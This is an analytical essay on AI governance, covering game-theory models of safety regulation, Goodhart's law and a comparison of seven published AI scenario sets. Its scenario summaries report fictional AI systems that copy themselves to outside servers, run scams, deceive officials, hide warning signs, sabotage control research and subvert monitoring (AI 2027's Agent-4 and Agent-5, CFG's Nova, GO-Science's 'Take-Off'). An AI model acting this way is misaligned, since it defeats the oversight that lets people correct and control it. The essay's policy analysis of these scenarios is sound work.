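Rules can also displace safety work even when the same people do the paperwork. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The builder invests in safety first, the specialist can add more, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

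In the simplest version, the companies have equal costs and split revenue equally. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is below its current level, the general company can stop investing and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The general company earns a little less revenue but saves all its costs, so its profit rises, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

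Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, a minimum with this effect exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. Setting minimums for both can have the opposite effect. If the general company must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more, because each can count on the other to meet its minimum.

"Weak" in the title refers to a low minimum, not poor enforcement. Both companies comply in both cases, so the difference comes from whom the rule covers and how strict it is. The game shows that a sensible-looking rule can reduce safety even when nobody breaks it. It can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in practice, because it reduces safety to a single number and leaves out much else.

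### Goodhart's law and its limits

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a strong version, in which pushing hard enough on a proxy makes results on the real goal worse than before. The idea comes from overfitting in machine learning. A developer trains a model on one set of examples, hoping it will do well on others. At first the model improves on both, but later it keeps improving on the training examples while getting worse on the new ones. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that something similar happens when schools get very good at raising test scores and neglect broader skills.

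If this applied to AI rules, a misaimed regime would do more damage as its capacity grew, even if the error in its aim started out small. But the strong version doesn't hold for every proxy. *Constructing Goodhart* points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which pursuing a nearly correct measure does worse than pursuing nothing. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, pursuing it harder still helps on average across a wide range of cases.

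El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed. The strong version of Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are not so rare. Someone who pushes hard on the measure will then tend to find extreme cases that score very well on it but harm the goal. Nobody knows what this distribution looks like for AI rules.

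The analogy with training is also limited because a training algorithm keeps optimizing its proxy, while many rules only require companies to meet a threshold. A company that labels all its AI output gains nothing by labelling it twice, although it may still look for the cheapest way to comply. Mexico City's Saturday driving ban fits the weaker version of Goodhart's law better than the strong one, since Davis found almost no effect on air quality and no clear sign that it got worse.

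Remedies for overfitting work differently in AI models and institutions. Developers often test a model on examples not used in training and stop training when its results on them get worse. A regulator could do something similar by tracking attacks as well as compliance, but it may wait years for enough attacks to judge by. Very large AI models can also overfit less than medium-sized ones, but Sohl-Dickstein warns against copying that remedy by making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals.

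### When enforcing caution lowers welfare

In a race between developers, the right aim can depend on how dangerous the technology is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competitors racing to build the first dominant AI system in some field. In every round, each competitor either takes safety precautions or skips them. A competitor that skips them saves their cost and multiplies its speed by a factor v, but risks, with probability p, a setback that wipes out its gains. Competitors tend to copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread.

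If the prize is close, it matters far more than the earnings along the way. If two careful competitors can each expect a payoff of 1, two careless ones can each expect v(1 − p), where v reflects the gain from finishing sooner and p is the chance of losing everything. A careless competitor racing a careful one takes the whole prize and expects 2v(1 − p), while the careful one gets almost nothing.

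Competitors do better if all are careful when p is above 1 − 1/v, because v(1 − p) is then below 1. But carelessness spreads as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3v), because its two payoffs together, 3v(1 − p), then exceed the 1 that a careful competitor gets. With v at 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78.

| Probability of a setback (v = 1.5) | Behaviour that spreads | Behaviour that pays best for all competitors | Effect of enforcing precautions |
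|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.78 | Careful | Careful | Little or none |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Careless | Careful | Raises welfare |
| Below 0.33 | Careless | Careless | Lowers welfare |

For example, at p = 0.6, two careless competitors each have an expected payoff of 0.6, and an authority that makes them careful raises it to 1. At p = 0.2, their expected payoff is 1.2 each, and the same authority lowers it to 1, so better enforcement means a greater loss of welfare. With more than two competitors, the middle zone grows, so precautions need enforcing over a wider range of p.

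If the prize is far away, everyday earnings matter more and caution often spreads by itself. Han and colleagues find conditions in which it spreads too far. The authority's capacity itself then does harm, and welfare would rise if it caught fewer careless developers.

"Welfare" in this model is the average payoff of the competitors. In an extension, setbacks also hit rivals, and the thresholds for a close prize stay the same. Neither version counts losses to outsiders, such as households that lose power in a blackout. Counting them would shrink the range in which carelessness raises welfare, so a government can't use the threshold of 0.33 to decide when it can safely leave developers alone.

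An authority that wants to enforce precautions only where they help has to know the risk in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, doubt that an authority can know this, especially early in the life of a technology. In their model, competitors choose whether to promise to be careful, and only those who break the promise are punished. The authority needs to know less because competitors decide for themselves whether to commit. In their simulations, this approach avoids suppressing useful risk-taking, and in the middle zone it produces more safety than punishment alone.

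People may not behave as the race model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play a similar game, in which unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% levels in how often people chose the unsafe option, although the 0.78 threshold lies between them. This doesn't refute the earlier model, because the games differ in several ways. For instance, only winners risked a setback in the experiment.

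Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. These patterns came from exploratory analyses of an experiment that included no regulator. Still, they suggest that a rule that only raises the penalty for each company could miss part of the problem, and they give some support to Fernández Domingos and Han's recommendation to reduce competitive pressure.

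Simulated players are not yet a good substitute for human ones. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the race with AI language models as players and found that some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game. Language models with similar overall rates of unsafe play also responded differently to rivals. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises race models in general for mostly assuming that the winner takes everything and for neglecting the social setting.

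### The case for a single scale

Capacity alone predicts loss fairly well in the simple model, even if capacity and aim are unrelated, which gives some support to a single governance scale. If we pick two regimes at random, with every combination of C and w equally likely, the one with more capacity leaves the smaller loss about 84% of the time. With a side cost of s = 40, that figure drops to 65%, not much better than the 50% from guessing.

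The single scale ranks regimes more accurately if authorities' aim improves with their capacity. This is plausible, since skilled officials are more likely to notice that a rule isn't working and to know what to try next. Suppose aim improves exactly in step with capacity, so that w = C. Without a side cost, the loss falls steadily as capacity rises, and the scale ranks every pair of regimes correctly. With a side cost of s = 40, the loss rises slightly to 101 at C = 0.1 and then falls to 20, so the scale misranks only some very weak regimes.

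A few exceptions might not matter much in a ranking of many countries, but they matter more in a scenario set, because readers may need to consider a capable authority with unusually bad aim even if it is rare.

### Building capacity before anyone knows the right aim

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now and mostly hold off on regulating it. The two also wrote *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, so they are well aware that rules can miss their target. They start from four assumptions:

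- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their risks.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building competent institutions takes years.

If a government waits until the dangers are obvious, it will have to hire experts, set up secure testing and design legal powers in a hurry. Winter and Bullock expect the resulting rules to be harsh, incompetent or both. Detailed rules written today will probably be based on wrong guesses, and rules are hard to change once they exist. Winter and Bullock therefore favour measures that keep options open, such as reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protection, testing of advanced models and much better pay for government experts. They think these measures would cost companies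 little. For example, they estimate that a proposed American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Their proposal is "radical" in that it would let governments spend almost unlimited money on these measures.

The simple model shows roughly why this might be worthwhile. Suppose s is 40 and a government can raise its capacity from 0.4 to 0.9 before it knows how good its aim, w, will be. If w turns out to be 0.9, the extra capacity lowers the loss by 35, from 72 to 37. If w turns out to be 0.1, it raises the loss by 5, from 104 to 109. Raising capacity therefore reduces the expected loss if the chance of good aim is better than one in eight. But if s is 200, the loss falls by 27 with good aim and rises by 77 with bad aim, so the chance of good aim must be above 74%.

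Winter and Bullock's proposals would improve those odds, because much of the capacity they want is for gathering information. They also want agencies to be able to update definitions without a new law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than a legislature.

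One objection is that a government with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Extra capacity might then make aim worse, or lead the government to act when it would have done better to wait. Winter and Bullock admit that they can't rule this out, and they rely on elected politicians to oversee the agencies. They take the risk of deliberate abuse even more seriously, so they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They prefer capacities that are hard to turn against citizens, such as skill at testing models.

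Winter and Bullock's position is more selective than a general call for strong governance. They hope that optimists and pessimists about AI can agree on building capacity even if they disagree about how to use it. That agreement would be easier to reach for model testing than for the power to shut companies down.

### Evidence that capacity and aim move together or apart

Winter and Bullock treat it as generally accepted that better information helps agencies make better decisions. That is probably true, but an agency can collect excellent information about the wrong thing, so the claim doesn't show how closely aim follows capacity.

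The historical cases show no consistent relationship between capacity and aim. The link that Limberg and colleagues found between administrative capacity and useful environmental rules could reflect better enforcement as well as better aim. The American government learned to raise its limit on supercomputer exports but was slow to replace the poor measure it was based on. In the formerly Prussian municipalities, the aim reversed while capacity stayed high.

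A better test would score many real agencies on capacity and aim, as scenario teams do with invented ones. Researchers would have to score aim without looking at an agency's reputation or results, or capable agencies would automatically get credit for good aim. A strong correlation between the two scores would support the single scale, and a group of capable agencies with low aim scores would count against it.

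Even a strong correlation would leave open whether capacity improves aim or whether, for example, rich countries tend to have both. Researchers could compare agencies that gained staff or money for reasons unrelated to aim with similar agencies that did not. If capacity improves aim, the first group should replace failing rules sooner. If it only improves enforcement, compliance should rise while the rules' goals, objects and proxies stay the same.

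The kind of capacity probably matters, since analysts who track attacks are more likely to improve a rule's aim than extra inspectors are. Speed matters too, because an agency that needs four years to correct a rule will usually be behind if the technology makes its rules obsolete every two years. Some agencies can't correct their aim at all because the legislature wrote it into the law, so their officials may have to enforce a rule even when they know exactly what is wrong with it.

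## Which published AI scenario sets show capable but misaimed regimes

Some published sets of AI scenarios contain a capable authority with a bad aim, usually a government trying to win a race to build advanced AI. Of the seven sets below, only the one from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) clearly includes a regulator that faithfully enforces the wrong rule, like the labelling authority in the invented grid.

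### A coding rule

The same four questions apply to every set:

1. Is governance an axis, a detail inside the stories, or absent?
2. Do the authors describe whether anyone can enforce the rules?
3. Do the authors explain what the rules are for?
4. Does any story show enforcement working while a harm that the authors name goes largely unaddressed or grows?

On question 4, a clear case meets three conditions: the government's orders mostly take effect, the authors themselves name the harm, and the story traces the harm at least partly to what the government was trying to do. For example, if smugglers evade a ban on chip exports, the government lacks capacity. If the ban works but a company at home loses control of its AI, the government may have plenty of capacity but the wrong aim. A case is borderline if the reader has to infer one of the conditions, or if the government deals with much of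 the harm.

"Enforcement" here includes getting things built as well as getting rules obeyed, because governance capacity covers both. A government that orders a secret AI project and gets it built therefore counts as capable.

### Results for seven sets

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, built a two-by-two grid of scenarios for its 2026 expert survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built another for a 2024 strategy meeting. GO-Science wrote five stories for British officials, and CFG's *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four strategies that governments might follow.

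The remaining two come from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, and gives it two endings. *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, a way to avoid that race, and contrasts it with four alternatives.

| Set | Place of governance | Ability to enforce | Purpose of the rules | Capable but misaimed regime |
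|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | One of two axes | At one end of the axis | Not on the axis | None |
| OECD | Both axes | Left out | On both axes | Borderline: two worlds |
| GO-Science | Part of one axis in six, and story detail | In some stories | In some stories | Clear: Take-Off |
| CFG | Story detail | Described | Described | Clear: Unstable pause, Silicon blackmail, Hot war. Borderline: Licensed utopia |
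| Barnett and Scher | Main difference between the scenarios | Described | Described | Borderline: US National Project |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues (*AI 2027*) | Story detail | Described | Described | Clear: race ending, until the end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project (*AI 2040*) | Subject of the plan | Described | Described | None in Plan A, for the harms it targets |

These seven sets are not a random sample, so they can't show how rare such stories are in AI scenarios overall. They also aren't independent, since CFG gathered informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team, and Barnett and Scher cite *AI 2027*. CFG follows ten endings in detail, one as far as 2196, while CFR gives each of its worlds only a name and two labels, so a reader has far more chances to find a mismatch in CFG's set. A second reader might also classify some borderline cases differently.

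### Grids that describe half of a regime

People who took the CFR survey placed the world of 2035 on two sliders from 0 to 100. One ran from two or three actors able to build the most advanced AI to dozens of them. The other ran from "fully coherent" governance, in which all major countries "adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms", to "fully fragmented" governance, in which each major country has its own competing framework. Crossing the two gives four worlds:

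| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated capability | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| Diffused capability | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, though only 237 people answered every section. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a mean coherence score of 32 and a median of 29. More than 80% of respondents scored coherence below 50, and 52% scored it below 30. They disagreed much more about capabilities, which 46% expected to stay concentrated and 54% expected to spread. Only 10% chose a capabilities score between 40 and 60. Most respondents therefore expect one of the two fragmented worlds, but they are split over which.

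Brandt and Segal presumably reversed the questionnaire's scale before publishing the scores. On the questionnaire, 0 stood for full coherence, so a raw score of 32 would mean fairly coherent governance, but they describe the scores as low coherence. Low coherence also fits the other answers, since respondents expected countries to adopt competing standards.

CFR recruited people from its own members and a network of partner institutes. Among those who answered questions about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Brandt and Segal present the results as expert expectations and don't claim that the results represent a wider population.

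The governance axis is a poor measure of capacity, even leaving aim aside. At the coherent end, countries share rules and obey them, and somebody enforces them. The fragmented end is defined only by countries having separate rules. It therefore includes both a world in which China, the United States and the European Union each enforce their own rules effectively and a world in which none of them enforces anything. A treaty that everyone signs and then ignores has no obvious place on the axis.

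Neither end of the axis specifies what the rules are for. Full coherence could mean a treaty that keeps AI from helping terrorists, or one that protects today's AI companies from new competitors. The questionnaire mentions purposes only later, in a question about who will set global standards, which CFR defines as norms, rules and benchmarks for matters such as safety, transparency and fairness. CFR had respondents choose between possible standard-setters but didn't ask which of those purposes the standards would serve.

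The respondents worried about aim when they had the chance. Regulatory capture by powerful AI firms was one of their top concerns about domestic institutions, alongside lost jobs and democratic backsliding. A captured regime can be coherent, so this worry can't affect anyone's position on the slider.

Respondents' answers about a binding international treaty raise a similar problem. More than 70% thought a treaty would make governance more coherent, and 43% thought it would concentrate AI capabilities. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control. A treaty that limits advanced AI to a few countries could be a sensible safety measure or a cartel, and "Regulated Bipolarity" would describe both.

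"Inclusive Governance" has the opposite fault, because the name adds something the axes don't contain. Dozens of actors could build advanced AI under common rules that exclude most of the world's people from its benefits. CFR also asked respondents to rank the four worlds by their effect on international stability, and an attractive name could well influence such a ranking.

The OECD's grid includes governance aims, which CFR's lacks. The OECD's Global Strategy Group met on 15 and 16 October 2024 to discuss the future of global AI governance, especially its implications for emerging and developing economies. The OECD's grid crosses "safety and responsibility" with "inclusion and access". In the ideal world, the global system secures trustworthy AI that benefits everyone. In each of the two middling worlds, it puts one of these aims ahead of the other, and in the worst world it achieves neither.

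Both middling worlds in the OECD's grid are misaimed by design. In one, AI is safe but kept from poorer countries, so the system is misaimed if the reference harm is exclusion. In the other, AI spreads quickly and carelessly, so the system is misaimed if the reference harm is accidents. Both are borderline examples of capable but misaimed regimes, because the grid doesn't specify whether anyone can enforce the rules. The OECD reserves failure on both aims for the worst world, which suggests but doesn't establish that each middling world achieves the aim it favours.

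Capacity doesn't vary separately in this grid. The OECD describes its dimensions as things a governance system can *prioritise* to varying degrees, but it describes the worst world as one in which neither is *achieved*. A system that prioritises both safety and access but achieves neither, because it has no staff, no money and no power over AI companies, would share a corner with a system that prioritises neither. The first system needs resources and the second needs different priorities, so a policy test in that corner could easily lead to the wrong remedy.

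### Regulators that enforce the wrong rule

In CFG's scenario "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova copies itself to outside servers in 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before anyone shuts it down. In February 2029 a safety-conscious AI company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. A single successful attack on the safeguards could let terrorists build a bioweapon. The company also warns that people could lose control of an AI during training, so it asks governments to pause development inside companies as well.

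The American and Chinese presidents agree to half of this. Companies cannot release more capable models to the public, but they can keep building them. The two countries also ban open models trained with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

In the ending "Unstable pause", the ban on releases works. By the middle of 2031 the leading American company has AI that matches specialist scientists in most fields, and only the ban keeps it from deploying this AI widely. But the companies have moved to designs that no longer reason in readable language, which makes the models much harder to inspect. Loss of control, the danger the safety-conscious company warned about, has become more likely even though everyone seems to obey the ban.

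The ban itself contributes to this. Academics and foreign safety institutes can't study the newest models because nobody may release them, so they have to experiment on older ones, which may not be sophisticated enough to hide deception. The more effectively governments enforce the ban, the less safety research outsiders can do, so this would be part of the side cost *s* in the simple model.

The presidents chose this rule because each could check whether the other country's companies released a model, but neither could reliably check what happened inside a secret data centre. A better-aimed rule would have been harder to enforce. CFG discusses chips that would monitor how people use them, but someone might disable the monitoring or manufacture chips without it. The governments in this story picked an aim that suited their capacity, and real governments may often do the same.

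More inspectors would achieve little in "Unstable pause", because companies aren't releasing forbidden models. Safety experts in the story propose giving a few trusted outside scientists access to the models. Both governments hesitate, since this could expose military secrets. A policy team could use the scenario to work out how to give this access safely.

"Licensed utopia", the other ending of "Diplomacy", begins with the same ban and turns out much better. Researchers make models more resistant to misuse, both countries relax the ban, and a company finds a way to detect whether a model is being deceptive. The ban targets the same thing in both endings, and this one turns out better because researchers make more progress, so the result doesn't show that the ban was well aimed.

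"Licensed utopia" later adds a treaty that does cover development. Companies need a licence, which requires them to use approved safety techniques and admit inspectors. This addresses loss of control, but the few companies that get licences come to dominate the market, and CFG lists concentrated power among its main concerns. The case is borderline because the treaty also imposes a 25% tax on AI and shares the money among its members, which addresses part of that harm.

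"Silicon blackmail" is also a clear case of a capable but misaimed regime when the reference harm is concentrated power. After a wave of deepfakes, including some of the President, American AI executives urge the White House to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The President then bars cloud companies from hosting the training of large open-weight models. The order also applies abroad, and the United States threatens tighter chip controls against anyone who ignores it.

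With most open models gone, five American companies dominate the market, and Europe has few alternatives when they threaten to leave. The order may be a reasonable defence against deepfakes, but it makes the concentration of power worse. The European Commission responds with higher penalties and surprise audits, and American companies start to withdraw. The Commission has laws and inspectors, but it can't enforce much against companies that Europe depends on and that can leave.

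In the alternative ending, "The agent economy", the United States also bans the release of large open models, but Europe responds by requiring any model built with public money to be open. Slightly worse open agents remain available, and customers who dislike the American companies can switch. The comparison isn't perfect, because Europe also gets a competitive AI company in this ending. Still, a single governance scale measuring how firmly the United States restricts open models would put both endings near the strong end, although power is much more concentrated in one than in the other.

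### Governments that want to win

GO-Science's "Take-Off" shows a government that controls AI tightly without making it safe. The government and the leading American companies have formed a partnership that decides who may use the most advanced systems. The government gets access first. The other members of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries) get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. Major developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, partly to prevent misuse, and the leading systems resist attempts to get round their safeguards.

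The partnership mostly achieves its aim, which is to stay ahead of China. The leading AI has developed goals that conflict with human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but officials dismiss such concerns and let it run critical systems. The AI's skill at deception contributes to this outcome, so a better aim for the partnership might not have been enough to prevent it.

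GO-Science rightly gives "Take-Off" the lowest score for global cooperation, but the American government has an unusual amount of control in this future. A reader who treats cooperation as a stand-in for governance may wrongly conclude that nobody is in charge.

In CFG's "Hot war", competence makes the harm worse. A secret American project combines the work of three AI companies and is running at full capacity by 2028. China falls behind and begins to fear that the United States will soon be able to defeat its nuclear weapons. A less successful American project might have frightened it less. China's president proposes a pause on military AI, linked to demands over Taiwan, and the Americans refuse because they can't verify it. A month later, Chinese troops land in Taiwan.

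Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They rate four scenarios on four risks. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide. In "Light-Touch", things continue roughly as they are now, with little government intervention. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down by threatening to attack AI projects.

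| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and people who are less worried about AI would surely lower many of them, but the pattern is more interesting than the levels. The government does far more in the US National Project than in Light-Touch, and this reduces the risk of misuse from high to low. But it also raises the risks of war and lock-in from mid to high, and leaves the risk of loss of control high. Ranking the two scenarios from weak to strong governance would hide most of these differences.

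The US National Project scenario largely shows a capable state with a contested aim. Barnett and Scher think the project could impose safeguards centrally and keep dangerous AI from spreading to more actors. They base the scenario on stories told by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of the strategy, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The project's supporters could argue that American dominance would itself reduce the danger from other countries' AI, but Barnett and Scher think the rush to achieve it leaves too little time for caution.

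This scenario set is a borderline case because it lists things that might go wrong instead of telling one story, and some of them are failures of capacity, such as China overtaking the United States or terrorists getting hold of the technology anyway. Its two examples of misaligned AI are especially useful for separating capacity from aim. In one, making AI safe is so hard that nobody manages it. In the other, it is easy, but the government rushes and fails anyway. Only the government that rushed clearly had the ability to avoid the harm, and it used that ability for something else.

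Barnett and Scher's preferred scenario has a milder version of the same problem. An Off Switch is almost entirely a matter of capacity, since a government can build the means to halt AI without deciding when to use them. Winter and Bullock recommend a similar approach for regulation in general. Barnett and Scher warn that central control of computing power could also serve an authoritarian government, and they rate the risk of lock-in as mid even in this scenario.

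The race ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* shows how a bad aim can destroy capacity. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI, Agent-4, that seems to be sabotaging research into controlling it. After a leak in October 2027, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders and tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but now has the oversight it needed.

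Researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders decide they have dealt with the problem. But the absence of warning signs is a poor proxy for safety when the AI is clever enough to hide them.

The committee could apparently still have stopped Agent-4 at that point. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises, so they evidently thought events could have gone another way. In the race ending, the American lead grows to three months, as the government wanted. By mid-2028, a successor called Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring system, and officials accept nearly everything it recommends.

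A scenario team that scored this government only at the end would find it weak and might recommend giving the overseers more power. The overseers had that power in October 2027 and voted to carry on. Teams should therefore score both capacity and aim when the decision is made as well as at the end, at least in stories that run for several years.

### When aim is better than enforcement

These sets also include regimes with good aims but patchy enforcement. In GO-Science's "Augmented Growth", allied countries agree on safety standards for the most capable AI. Countries only partly comply with wider international standards, and some governments suspect others of cheating. Even so, AI systems mostly behave as intended and defenders stop most large-scale attacks, so the standards seem to do some good.

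It is hard to tell how much good the standards did, because GO-Science also credits technical progress after some dangerous incidents and AI that helps with defence. The standards might have caused some of that progress, or they might just have arrived at the same time.

GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on several factors. The security score is high when AI stays under control and malicious use is limited, and the cooperation score is high when nations agree on shared standards.

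| Story | Security | Cooperation | Governance in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | 3 | Governments control trade in key AI inputs, and legal limits restrict what AI may do |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 | Western rules have little effect on the leading Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 | Allies share safety standards, with partial compliance elsewhere |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 1 | The US government steers its leading companies |
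| Take-Off | 1 | 1 | An American partnership controls access and dismisses safety concerns |

"Transformation Economy" combines good security with poor cooperation, so GO-Science doesn't assume that AI can be safe only if nations cooperate. None of the scenarios has the reverse combination, in which nations agree on shared standards but AI is still dangerous. A future with a well-run international regime that regulates the wrong thing would fit that description. With only five scenarios, GO-Science had to leave out most combinations, so the gap doesn't prove bias.

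Some of the governance in the stories also makes no difference. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", the American government uses policy levers to influence the direction, impact and applications of the leading companies' AI. Unemployment stays stable in one story and reaches recession levels in the other. GO-Science doesn't explain in either story what the government is trying to achieve, so a reader can't tell whether it tried to protect jobs and failed or never tried.

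In "Open Frontier", Western governments have rules but struggle to limit the damage from AI, because many of the leading systems are Chinese. They lack the capacity to govern foreign systems, though they might enforce the same rules very well against their own companies.

In CFG's "Multipolar world", the regime has the right aim but doubtful enforcement. After a nuclear standoff over Taiwan, the United States and China agree to pause some military AI programmes. Independent auditors watch data centres and chip factories, but they can't rule out hidden sites, and ordinary commercial use becomes hard to distinguish from forbidden training. Better inspection would help here, unlike in "Unstable pause". A policy team could use both scenarios to test whether its proposals improve enforcement, aim or both.

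In *AI 2040*, capacity and aim are both good, as expected, because the AI Futures Project offers Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists loss of control, concentrated power and governments' lack of time to make policy among the problems that concern the plan's authors.

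*Introducing Plan A* also explains how governments would enforce the deal. They would tell chip factories to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Readers who doubt that figure can dispute governments' capacity to enforce the deal without also disputing its aim.

A different reference harm could change the verdict. Under Plan A, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Someone who mainly fears mass unemployment might call the deal capable but misaimed, since governments enforce it well and most people still end up without paid work.

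The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* divides its objections to Plan A in a similar way. Some are reasons to expect the plan to fail at its authors' own goals, and others are reasons to expect it to destroy things the critic personally cares about. Better enforcement might answer some objections of the first kind, but it could worsen the damage described in the second.

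## Why scenario builders treat more regulation as safer

Scenario builders may treat strong governance as safe governance for several reasons. Published methods document some of these, and others are guesses about how people work. The seven published scenario sets follow this default to different degrees, so any explanation has to allow for exceptions.

### Strength is easier to score than aim

A team can describe a regulator's strength by counting inspectors, fines and laws. Limberg and colleagues, for example, counted environmental rules without assessing which ones were well designed. To score a regulator's aim, a team has to name a harm and then work out how much of it would remain if everybody obeyed, and people disagree about both steps.

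The harm from a bad aim is also hard to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists harms that premature or poorly designed AI regulation might cause. (Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) Compliance costs could favour large companies over startups, and some rules could cripple defensive uses of AI. Researchers might also drop projects, and nobody can count the discoveries that would have followed. Sarma and colleagues call such harms "diffuse and delayed", which makes them easy to underweight next to a vivid disaster, so a scenario writer will mention a blackout but may not think of a defensive tool that nobody built.

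This explains why researchers prefer to measure strength, but a scenario writer invents the regulator and can give it any aim without measuring it. Measurement matters to the writer mainly after the scenarios are written. GO-Science asks officials what they would need to monitor to know which future they are heading for, and a team that expects this question may prefer factors it can count. The difficulty of measuring aim is well documented, but the idea that this influences scenario teams is conjecture.

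### Leaving out the sponsor's own policy

GO-Science lists independence from policy as a key principle of its 2026 scenarios, which leave out the UK government's own interventions. It suspects that public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people adopt AI, particularly if it leads to significant government intervention, but it excludes such intervention as beyond the scenarios' scope.

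The rule keeps the scenarios usable for stress tests, but the sponsor's officials know their own regime best, so it would be the most natural setting for showing the wrong rule being enforced well.

The rule excludes well-aimed British policies too, so by itself it doesn't favour regulation. The surrounding text favours it more clearly. GO-Science warns that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention", and adds that more positive futures are possible with "the right intervention". In its outlooks to 2040 for "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", unemployment keeps rising unless someone intervenes. The reader therefore sees detailed harm in stories where the British government does nothing, but reads about improvement only in general remarks that don't describe the intervention or say what aim would make it "right".

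GO-Science does cover misaimed policy in a separate exercise, in which officials imagine that a policy they expect to work has failed. In its example, the government and leading AI laboratories have agreed on a set of checks, which might fail because nobody can evaluate "general intelligence" across all its applications. An AI system could then pass every check and still be dangerous, which is close to a capable but misaimed regime with a faulty proxy. A team that runs only the stress test would miss this case.

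Departments can also reintroduce governance into the scenarios when they adapt them. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the scenarios and reinterpreted the uncertainty about security as whether governance frameworks can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". This is a useful question for a health department, but it again merges capacity with aim, because the answer would be "no" both for a framework that nobody can enforce and for one that manages the wrong risk.

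The rule and its purpose are documented, but its effect on how readers see regulation is an inference. The rule can't explain scenario sets by think tanks, which have no policies of their own to exclude. It also allows scenarios in which foreign governments go wrong, as the American government does in "Take-Off".

### A few recurring plots

Writers may also treat regulation as safe because they reuse familiar plots. Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario Archetypes*, looked for such plots in scenarios about sustainability. Their project tested whether today's sustainability measures in British cities would still work in 40 years, and they wanted to know whether they could use existing scenarios instead of writing new ones. They found more than 450 scenarios from 1997 to 2011 and sorted over 150 of them into six archetypes, which they took from an international team called the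 Global Scenario Group:

- *Market Forces*: free markets and economic growth shape the world.
- *Policy Reform*: governments push hard for sustainability.
- *New Sustainability Paradigm*: people's values change, and they build new global institutions.
- *Eco-Communalism*: people live in small, self-reliant communities.
- *Fortress World*: elites retreat into protected enclaves and control an impoverished majority.
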